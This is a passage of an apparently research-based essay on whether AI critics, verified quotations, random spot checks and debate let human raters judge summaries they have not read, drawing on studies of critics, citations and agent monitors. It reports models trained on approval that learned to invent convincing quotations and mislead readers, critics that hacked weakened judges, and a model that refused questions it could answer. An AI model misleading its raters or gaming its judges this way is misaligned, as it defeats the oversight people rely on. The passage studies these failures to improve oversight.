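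The overlap is incomplete, and a second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so some or all of the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited model output. The study gives some reason to prefer a critic from another developer, but does not show that the critic's errors are independent of those made by the model that wrote the material.

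### Critics that always find something

An objection carries little information if the critic would have objected anyway. The 2022 critic was close to this, because it had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. The model's own helpfulness scores were meant to show which critiques were good, but a rater without the source has to take those scores on trust too.

Pradhan and Goley found the same tendency in models that nobody had forced to object. They gave claims from business and public health, some with valid statistics and some with impossible ones, to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When asked for a statistical review of a single claim, all six models criticised every valid claim they were given. A reader therefore could not tell from an objection alone whether a claim was sound.

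The content of the objections was sometimes more informative. One claim gave a customer retention rate of 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The models identified this specific problem at least 95% of the time, and a rater could confirm it with a standard formula, which gives an interval about 3.5 points wide. The models did much worse on the impossible p-value in a marketing claim, which the best of them identified only 23% of the time.

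The retention example is a real exception to the indistinguishability argument, because the claim contains the numbers that refute it. Readers often can't check critiques of summaries this way. For example, they can't calculate which of Yafa's parents the soldiers took.

Pradhan and Goley then put the same claims into a workplace message thread in which four parties gave conflicting estimates, and asked the models for their own estimate. The models now objected far too little. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased a party's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. In the retention scenario, the models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on it even then. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious but still decided to give the analyst's figures significant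 weight.

How often a model objects seems to depend heavily on its instructions. A rater who sees only the critiques may not know those instructions, and so can't tell whether the model objects rarely or routinely.

Telling the models what to look for only partly helped. With a checklist that named the exact statistical checks, Opus 4.5 gave less weight to both the impossible statistics and the valid ones. On Pradhan and Goley's scale, where 1 means following the party completely, the weight fell by 0.39 for the impossible statistics and 0.18 for the valid ones. They call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too harsh, because the model still told the two apart to some extent.

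### Critics that learn to persuade

So far the critic has been fallible but not skilled at persuading raters. Training can make it persuasive, because a developer who rewards a critic whenever raters accept its critiques rewards persuasion, and rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

The best-known evidence concerns models that answer questions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. The reward came from models of human approval, and nobody told the language model to deceive. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers the passage, a question with two possible answers, the model's choice and argument, and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

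Training the model led readers to accept more of its answers but barely made them more accurate. With one reward model, readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With another, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not stopped trying. In a parallel experiment with programs, students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model was trained and 47.9% after.

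Training changed the model's arguments in ways that would also work for a critic. The model had invented evidence before, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, readers found its invented evidence convincing. In one case it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and it stopped contradicting itself.

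If training had the same effect on critiques, it would undo part of the rater's contribution in the Bayes example. Suppose the more careful rater's acceptance of invalid critiques rises by 24 points, from 30% to 54%, and everything else stays the same. The chance of a flaw after an accepted objection then falls from 84% to 74%. If acceptance of invalid critiques reached 90%, the rater would accept valid and invalid critiques equally often, and the chance of a flaw would be back at 63%.

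This experiment is limited evidence about critics, because the model was small and is now old, three minutes is short for a passage of that length, and the readers were judging answers rather than critiques. The readers did have the source, though, and a rater without it could not have exposed an invented quotation in any amount of time. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on whether its answers were correct, and that model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, and a developer who knows which critiques are valid can avoid it. OpenAI had some of this knowledge when it trained CriticGPT, because contractors had inserted many of the bugs themselves.

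Later work found similar effects with stronger models. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before deciding earned high scores by learning to write outputs that exploit judges. These outputs also did well on a widely used benchmark. Critics have learned similar behavior. Kenton and colleagues report that a critic facing a weakened judge model routinely invented quotations. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that their critic learned to criticize every solution harshly, and the judge then rejected more correct solutions.

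### When it is reasonable to trust a critic

A defender of critiques can accept most of this and still ask what is wrong with trusting a critic. People rely on what others tell them for most of what they know, and philosophers who study testimony have argued that this can be rational.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim by having good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. If knowing something required holding the evidence for it yourself, nobody would know the paper's result. Hardwig also argued that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone may be less rational than one who defers.

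This leaves the problem of choosing an expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't assess the evidence directly can choose between two experts who disagree. A rater who hasn't read the source is in a similar position when the author and the critic give conflicting accounts of it. Goldman considered whether the novice could rely on the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other people's assessments, signs of bias or self-interest, and the experts' past records.

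Several of these are weak guides to whether a critic deserves trust. A model that has learned to persuade can produce good-sounding arguments for a bad critique. Agreement between models counts for less when they share errors. A rater can check for bias, and should ask whether the developer rewarded the critic for accuracy or for getting its critiques accepted, but the answer won't show whether a particular critique is right. The critic's track record is more promising, and Goldman thought such records might be the novice's best source of evidence.

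If tests have shown that the critic catches 80% of flaws and objects to 20% of sound summaries, the rater can justifiably treat an objection as a 63% chance of a flaw. The rater may have no comparable evidence about the author. In that case, the rater has transferred trust to the party with better evidence of reliability, which will improve the rater's verdicts.

Even if this reply is correct, the main point holds, because the rater adds nothing to the critic's verdict. Goldman describes a similar case in which a follower believes whatever a guru says, whether it is true or false. Anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the follower's agreement. Likewise, in the Bayes example, a rater who accepts valid and invalid critiques equally often does not change the odds set by the critic's verdict.

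A developer could replace a rater who always follows the critic with a rule that rejects every summary the critic objects to, and get the same training data at lower cost. With such a rater, Shi and colleagues' claim that oversight ultimately rests on human judgement would be true only in the sense that a person entered the critic's verdict.

A judge that defers can also miss out on a good critic's help. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic reliably helped a weak judge model only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. A judge that merely summarised the critic's position did not get this benefit, even from a better critic. However, these judges could see the puzzles, so they could check the objections against them.

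### Building a record when nobody reads the sources

Trusting a critic because of its track record requires someone to have checked when it was right. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't assess the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction but can look at the sky on the day. Summaries are rarely followed by an event that shows whether the critic was right. Someone has to read the story to find out whether it was right about Yafa's father.

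*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of AI agents, describes a regress in checking judge models. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct verdicts to compare with its own. Getting them means either doing the work the judge was supposed to save or using a stronger judge, whose accuracy someone must then measure. A person can end the regress by reading some of the sources, but adding another critic only continues it.

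That need not mean reading all of them. If auditors read the sources behind 100 random summaries from the Bayes example, they would come across about 38 objections, enough to estimate the share of valid ones to within about 15 percentage points. Getting within 5 points would take about 360 objections, or roughly 950 summaries, whether the critic goes on to review ten thousand summaries or ten million. Auditors could cut the reading by more than half by checking only the summaries that drew objections, but then they would learn nothing about the flaws the critic missed.

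Auditors can build a record for critics of ordinary articles, then, and trust based on that record would rest on somebody having read the sources. Building one is harder for sources that no auditor has the time or expertise to read, which is where critics would be most useful. Developers could test the critic on shorter or easier sources and assume that it does equally well on the rest. Saunders and colleagues noticed no decline when their critic reviewed passages nearly twice as long as any it had trained on. That is mildly encouraging, but a book can be fifty times as long, and nobody can confirm that the assumption holds for books without reading some.

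Even a good record may not apply to the case at hand, because it describes one version of the critic reviewing a certain mix of authors. It may no longer hold after the developer retrains the critic or uses it on a closely related model. A good average can also hide a failure on one kind of claim. Yue and Vance trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using the judges' verdicts as the reward. With a strict judge, one model came to refuse to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before. It could still name most of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

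The usual statistics did not reveal the damage. Per 100 questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, about the same as the 26.6 refused by models trained with equally strict random rejections. But with strict judges, the refusals were concentrated in certain categories. An audit of a critic could miss a blind spot in the same way unless it recorded results separately for each kind of claim. To measure ten equally common kinds to within 5 points each, auditors would need to read the sources behind about 9,500 summaries.

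## Evidence a rater can check without the whole source

A good track record is a reason to believe a critic in general, but it cannot show whether the critic is right about the summary the rater is judging. On the third view, a critique replaces reading the source to the extent that it comes with *checkable evidence*, which is material the rater can test without reading the rest of the source. One example is a quotation that a program has matched against the source.

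Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue for a general version of this idea, that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the system's recommendation. They compared 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five of the tasks the explanation allowed verification, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people also gained when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew how the studies had turned out.

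If an AI system says only that a maze has a way through, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. But if the system also draws the route, the person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

Help that a person can check is useful even from a poor assistant. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, and an assistant that is right only 10% of the time but always lets the person see whether it is right. The person accepts the correct 10% and classifies the rest unaided, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who always deferred to the assistant would be right 10% of the time. Unlike the person in this example, a rater without the source cannot fall back on doing the task alone after rejecting a critique.

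### What one passage can show

A critic's ability to attach useful evidence depends on what the critique claims. One passage can confirm a contradiction or an omission, but it can't confirm that a claim has no support in the source. The table also lists what would refute each kind of critique.

| The critic objects that | What would confirm the critique | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| the summary contradicts the source | one passage | one passage that agrees with the summary |
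| the summary leaves out something important | one passage, together with the summary | the summary, if it does mention the point |
| nothing in the source supports a claim | the whole source | one passage that supports the claim |

Mazes have a similar asymmetry, which Fok and Weld call one-sided verifiability. A valid route proves that a maze can be solved, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze can't be.

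For the critique about the video game, the critic could attach the line that mentions Minecraft Steve. The rater would then only have to decide whether the omission matters.

The critic can't quote such a line about the hospital ship. At most, it could attach every passage about the ship. A program could collect these by searching for words such as "Mercy" and "Navy", and the rater would then read a few sentences instead of the whole article. But a word search can miss a passage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI-written research reports, tells its annotators that the writer may have paraphrased a source, so an exact match isn't guaranteed. If the search finds nothing, the critique is more likely to be valid, but this doesn't prove it.

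The rater could also ask the summary's author for a passage in the article that supports the claim. One supporting sentence would be enough to refute the critique. If the author searches and finds nothing, that is some evidence for the critique, but how much depends on how reliably the author finds support when it exists.

Saunders and colleagues used a similar division when they experimented with collecting quotations alongside critiques. Labelers who complained about missing information had to mark a passage in the source, while those who complained about accuracy only had to mark the words in the summary. This makes sense, because an unsupported claim may have no corresponding passage in the source.

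Software that checks citations must make the same distinction. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, instructs a judge model to label each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient material. The judge must point to a passage for any of the first three labels, and may not label a claim contradicted just because the software could not obtain its source. The judge must also decide separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and may not use other sources to make up for a bad citation. The same rule applies to the critique about the hospital ship.

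### How verified quotes work

A critic that attaches a passage can also make one up, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues did when it faced a weakened judge. A *verified quote* is a quotation that a program has matched word for word against the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used verified quotes to let models argue about science-fiction stories before judges who could not read them. The procedure has four steps:

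1. A model writes its argument and puts tags around anything it quotes from the story.
2. A program searches the story for the quoted words.
3. If the program finds them, it tags the quotation as verified. Otherwise it tags the quotation as unverified.
4. The judge reads the argument with these tags, under instructions to trust only verified quotations.

The judge no longer has to trust a model's claim that a sentence appears in the story. The judge must still trust the program that checks the quotations, and trust that someone gave it the right text, but both are much easier to audit than a critic's reading. The excerpts were short, since the whole exchange between two debaters could not exceed 900 words, while the stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in these debates, though the quotations were only one of the things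 that helped.

A rater can confirm that quoted words appear in a source without learning whether they represent it. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI system wrongly classifies as positive. The system highlights phrases from the review, including the writer's remark that the special effects "wowed me", even though the writer ends by calling the film terrible. Every highlighted phrase would pass a word-for-word match, but judging the review as a whole depends on the parts that the system didn't highlight. Highlighting works much better for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted encyclopedia answers it.

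A genuine quotation can also mislead out of context. Suppose the critic supports its objection about Yafa with a verified sentence in which soldiers take her father. If soldiers came twice in the story, the sentence might describe the other occasion, and the summary might be right about the winter of 1990. A program could reduce this risk by always showing the paragraphs around a quotation, so that the critic does not control where the excerpt stops, but the date might still be several pages away.

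The rater has to judge whether a quotation supports the critique. A program can confirm that "Minecraft Steve" appears in the story, but the rater has to infer that the story takes place in a game. If the program accepts only exact matches, it will also reject a real sentence in which the critic has changed a comma, so an unverified quotation isn't necessarily invented.

### What quotations have done for raters

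Verified quotes predate the debates about science fiction. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions and quoted a web page as evidence for each answer. The software could prevent misquotation by restricting the model's output, while it was quoting, to text that appeared in the page.

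Raters saw the question, the answer, the page's title and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. They judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Of the best version's answers, 80% passed both tests on short factual questions and 67% did on questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

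In one comparison that Menick and colleagues ran alongside GopherCite, raters saw the reference answer to a question with a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article, and only 3.5% of these answers passed. When the same kind of answer came with the paragraph that a human annotator had chosen as evidence, 83.5% passed. The raters were clearly checking whether the evidence supported the answer, not just whether the answer sounded right, and they could do this from an excerpt.

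However, a misleading sentence is harder to spot than an irrelevant one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, GopherCite often gave untrue answers that raters considered plausible and supported. One reason is that its sources could be false or fictional. This matters less for a summary, which only has to match its source. But Menick and colleagues also found that the model could select misleading evidence from authoritative sources, and a critic could do the same with an accurate article.

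Saunders and colleagues tested whether quotations help people judge critiques by retraining their critic to produce supporting quotations from the summary or the passage. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the software highlighted the quotation, and a button scrolled to it. The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. A simple program that highlighted the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the texts saved almost as much time.

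These labelers also had the whole passage, so we can't infer much from the result about raters who would have to depend on the quotations. An experiment to test that would hide the passage, show some raters critiques with verified quotes and others the same critiques without the quotes, and compare the two groups' acceptance gaps.

### Citations in long reports

An AI *deep research* system searches the web, sometimes going through hundreds of pages, and writes a report that cites evidence for many of its claims. Few readers will open all the pages, so they are in much the same position as a rater whose source takes time to consult.

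A citation can make an error very easy to expose. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written investment research, gives the example of a report that dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024 and cited a government page. The timetable on that page lists the closing date as 3 November. A reader can refute the claim from that one row, without any knowledge of competition law.

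In a harder case from the same benchmark, a report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but the researchers could not find the page it cited. They concluded that the page had never existed because the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no record of it. They may well be right, but this is another claim of absence, and archives do not save every page. Overall, the researchers found that readers could not verify 10–20% of claims from the citations.

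*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger problem. The researchers had 14 models write reports answering 130 research questions, then used software to pair each claim with its citation. They tested whether each link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

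Some of this gap may come from how the researchers scored the claims. The judge gave the same failing score to claims that the page contradicted, claims that the page did not mention and claims with an uncertain verdict, so the results do not measure how often claims were false. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences just before it, so it may have checked some sentences against pages the model had not cited for them. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, a fairly small sample for so many claims.

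Even so, the results show that checking only the easy parts of a citation can miss unsupported claims. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported fewer than half of the claims. When Onweller and colleagues let the models do more research, raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Link quality and relevance stayed about the same, so a reader who opened a few pages and glanced at their titles would have noticed nothing wrong. Newer models may do better.

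According to *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, existing citation checkers typically test only sentences that carry a citation. Reports do not repeat a citation for every sentence, so DEER's software traces uncited claims to citations elsewhere in the report and tests those claims too. A rater who checks only the critiques with quotations similarly leaves the others untested, and the critic decides which critiques get quotations.

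### The logs of AI agents

When an AI agent works on a long software project, the source is the record of what it did, and the user may be unable to follow all of it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors that read such material and report decisions the user should check. In one example, an agent's plan for cleaning up after a session risks deleting data the user wants to keep. One command and its output would be enough to show that an agent had deleted the data, but the user would need the complete record to confirm a monitor's objection that the agent never asked for permission.

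Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups related entries from the record or the code, shows how they are connected, and keeps each entry's original wording and location. The program follows fixed rules and does not use a language model. With it, most of the eight monitors they tested became better at identifying important decisions and locating the evidence for them. A user can then go straight from a monitor's report to the entry behind it.

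The monitors still missed a lot, and no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures on records of real sessions between users and coding agents. The experiments also didn't test the people who would read the monitors' reports. Sun and colleagues give five case studies in which people used the system on research tasks, but these only illustrate how it might help.

### When a passed check counts as evidence

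Checkable evidence can expose a false claim, but a rater also wants to know what to conclude when several checks find no errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a passed check is evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model responded. Testing whether GPT-5.4's links work does not meet this condition. All the links worked, including those attached to unsupported claims, so a working link was not evidence that a claim was supported.

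Their main example is a conference schedule that a model has labelled free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then repeatedly draws one at random. Each time, the model must identify the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the draw concerns a speaker who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails regardless of the model's output. If at least one of 100 requirements is violated, each draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a conflict.

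The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check. To decide when enough checks have passed, the organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person performs it correctly, and let *c* be a lower limit on the chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

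Each passed check divides the score by *p*. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser accepts a claim only when its score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

This works because the score does not grow on average if the claim is false. Each check then multiplies the score by 1/*p* with a probability of at most *p*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

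A failed check exposes a false claim even if a critic suggested the check, but a passed check means little if a model could have steered the rater towards claims that were sure to pass. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow up suspicious entries, provided that the organiser also draws requirements at random with a probability fixed in advance, so that the guarantee depends only on the random draws. A critic can likewise help a rater find a flaw in a summary, but a rater who wants evidence that the summary is sound should also check some claims chosen at random.

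### How many claims to check

If a summary makes 20 claims and one is false, a rater who checks 10 of them at random against the source has a 50% chance of missing the false one. To reduce that chance to 5%, the rater has to check 19, which is almost as much work as checking all 20.

Spot checks work much better when errors are common. If a fifth of the claims in a very long list are false, a single random check has an 80% chance of landing on a true claim, but the chance that 14 checks all do is only 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The table shows how many random checks are needed to keep the chance of missing every false claim in a very long list to 5%. The last column is for a person who notices the problem in only 90% of the false claims they examine.

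| Share of claims that are false | Person never makes a mistake | Person notices 90% of false claims examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 332 |

A rater can therefore learn with fairly little effort that a model often makes mistakes, but not that a particular summary has none. A critic helps most when it finds a single error. If it identifies the one false claim among the 20 and attaches the passage that contradicts it, the rater needs one check instead of 19. If it identifies no false claim, the rater still has 19 claims to check.

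The rater's mistakes affect the short list more than the table suggests. A rater who notices 90% of the false claims they examine still has a 10% chance of missing the false one after checking all 20 claims once. Reducing that chance to 5% requires checking some claims again.

The figure of 332 also applies to the conference schedule with 100 requirements, because Zhang and colleagues allow the same requirement to be drawn more than once. If the organiser draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and uses the rest for follow-up questions, the number rises to 1,663. Zhang and colleagues note that going through the list once would be enough if nobody made mistakes.

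So many checks also put sound schedules at risk, because the organiser might misread a record during any one of them and reject the schedule by mistake. If the organiser is guaranteed only a 90% chance of doing each check correctly, the guaranteed chance that a sound schedule passes all 332 is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. The real chance may be higher, since some mistakes would do no harm, but there is no guarantee of that.

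Some mathematical claims allow much more efficient checks. To test whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person with a calculator can multiply both the original tables and the model's answer by a random column of zeros and ones, then compare the results. If even one entry is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, which allows for human mistakes, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer to 3.3%. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand limits it to 6.2% under the same assumptions, because the longer calculation leaves more room for mistakes. Summaries have no obvious equivalent to this test. A false sentence about the hospital ship does not affect the sentences around it, so the rater will find the error only by happening to check that sentence.

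### What remains untested

Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for human reliability in these examples and have not measured how often people perform such checks correctly. An average from an experiment would not be enough, because the guarantee requires a lower limit on reliability that holds in every round, even if the model presents accurate evidence in a way that makes it hard to check.

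For summaries, the other quantity in the formula is also uncertain. If the rater picks a claim at random and the model has to support it with a verified quote, a false claim will pass whenever the source contains a passage that the rater mistakes for support. This is unlikely for a wrong date, such as February 2024 in the report about Amazon. It is much more likely for the claim that Los Angeles used the ship to move people away from hotspots, because a sentence about relieving crowded hospitals could seem to support it. Without an estimate of how often false claims pass this way, nobody can say how many passed checks are enough.

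The simulations in the paper do not fill this gap, because models played both parts. One model answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer, while another challenged it and decided whether to accept it. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without change 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, did better on the harder set, where Gemini accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

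The verifiers in these simulations chose their own questions and did not follow the rule for counting passed checks, so the simulations don't test the guarantee either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

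## Whether an opposing critic exposes what the first leaves out

A program can confirm a critic's quotations, and a rater can check some claims at random, but the critic still chooses which passages to quote, so the rater may never see one that would overturn the critique. One possible remedy is a second model that has also read the source and argues for the opposite verdict. In a *debate*, each model succeeds only if the other fails, so each has an incentive to quote the inconvenient passages the other leaves out.

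### What an opponent can add

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which people played both parts. In a science-fiction story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of humans, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

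The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted a real line, in which the ship tells the passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The writer argued that bounty hunters typically make this kind of demand. The quotation would pass a word-for-word check, and a rater with no other evidence might accept the inference. An opposing writer quoted another of the ship's lines, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you," and replied that the masters wanted to study the passengers.

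The opposing writer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, so a rater without the story can't confirm it. But the other writer had every reason to quote a mention of bounty hunters and didn't, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

An opponent could help in the same way with the critique about the hospital ship in Los Angeles. Suppose the rater thinks the critique has a 50% chance of being valid, and a second model defends the summary by looking for a supporting passage. If the defender would find such a passage 90% of the time when one exists, finding nothing raises the chance that the critique is valid to 91%. If it would find one only half the time, finding nothing raises the chance to 67%. If it always overlooks the same passages as the critic, finding nothing leaves the chance at 50%.

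Someone therefore has to measure how well the defender searches, just as someone has to measure the reliability of a single critic.

### Why opposed parties might reveal the truth

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed a general version of this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, a decision-maker must rely on people who know the facts and have a stake in the decision. They can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

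Sometimes one interested party is enough to bring out the facts. If a seller doesn't state how long a battery lasts, buyers can assume the worst, so every seller whose battery is better than the worst has a reason to publish the figure. But this only works if buyers know what the seller could have disclosed. A rater who hasn't read the story about Yafa doesn't know which passages the critic could have quoted, so they can't tell what is missing.

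An opposing critic can make up for the rater's ignorance of the source. Suppose the full story shows that soldiers took Yafa's father in the winter of 1990. The summary says they took her mother that winter, and a second model defends it by quoting a scene from another year in which soldiers take her mother. The critic can reply with the date of that scene and the passage about 1990, so the defender can't win by leaving them out. If the summary were right, the defender could likewise supply what the critic left out. Either way, the rater doesn't have to guess what is missing from each side's case.

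Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is poorly informed, competition alone does not guarantee that one party will reveal what another leaves out. It works if the parties' interests are opposed enough that, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one party would prefer the right choice, and if that party can prove the facts that support it. Two critics do not meet these conditions if both are rewarded for getting summaries rejected, or if they can only assert what the source contains.

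The model also allows a party to disclose everything it knows. A debater limited to a few hundred words can't do that with a 5,000-word story, so the side that is right also needs a short set of passages that settles the question and the skill to find them.

### One consultant or two debaters

Researchers compare debate with *consultancy* to find out what an opponent adds. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer unopposed, and the rater can usually ask it questions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this rater, and so is a rater with a single critic.

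In the standard version, researchers give the consultant the right answer to defend in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half, so a rater who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time. Accuracy is then easy to convert into an acceptance gap, here between right and wrong positions instead of valid and invalid critiques. The gap is twice the accuracy minus 100, so 50% accuracy means a gap of zero and 75% means a gap of 50 points. The same formula works for debates between a right and a wrong answer.

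The first experiments found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer, with one to three short extracts as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, could look at the story for 90 seconds. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the extracts from both sides. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

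In that experiment the two arguments did not respond to each other. The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the extracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these judges could search the story themselves, and even without the arguments they had extracts chosen by both sides, so they already had much of what an opponent can offer.

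In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. Most of their 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge could receive as much material from one consultant as from two debaters.

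A year later, Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and consultants. The table gives the accuracy of judges who could not read the story.

| Arguers and judges | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people argue, people judge | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 argues, people judge | not measured | 80% | 78% |
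| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, models judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Raters were clearly not just deferring to human consultants, since their acceptance gap was about 48 points. Adding an opponent widened the gap to 68 points, but only when the debaters were good enough. GPT-4 debaters brought no improvement in 2023. They often repeated quotations they had already used, and judges gave them an average of only 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments.

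The mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment fit the theory fairly well. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, the opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts the debater with the right answer failed to use the available evidence well. Each percentage is based on only about two dozen mistakes. The most common causes of error were similar in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

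Judges reached better verdicts in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% versus 5.8%), because an opponent had chosen some of what they saw. Consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for two debaters combined, and their sessions were longer.

Consultancy also left judges too confident. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −1.24 with a human consultant and −0.89 with human debaters.

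### Evidence, argument and rebuttal

An opposing critic presents new passages, argues for the other answer, and replies to the first side's arguments. Several experiments help separate the effects of these three contributions.

Quoted passages seem to help judges most. Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from extracts but not from arguments. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because without quotations the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They kept the arguments anyway because arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how people use models.

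Reading a case for each answer also helps the judge, even if neither side replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with several kinds of consultancy, again with a judge model that can't see the story. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a separate case for each answer.

| | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
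|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
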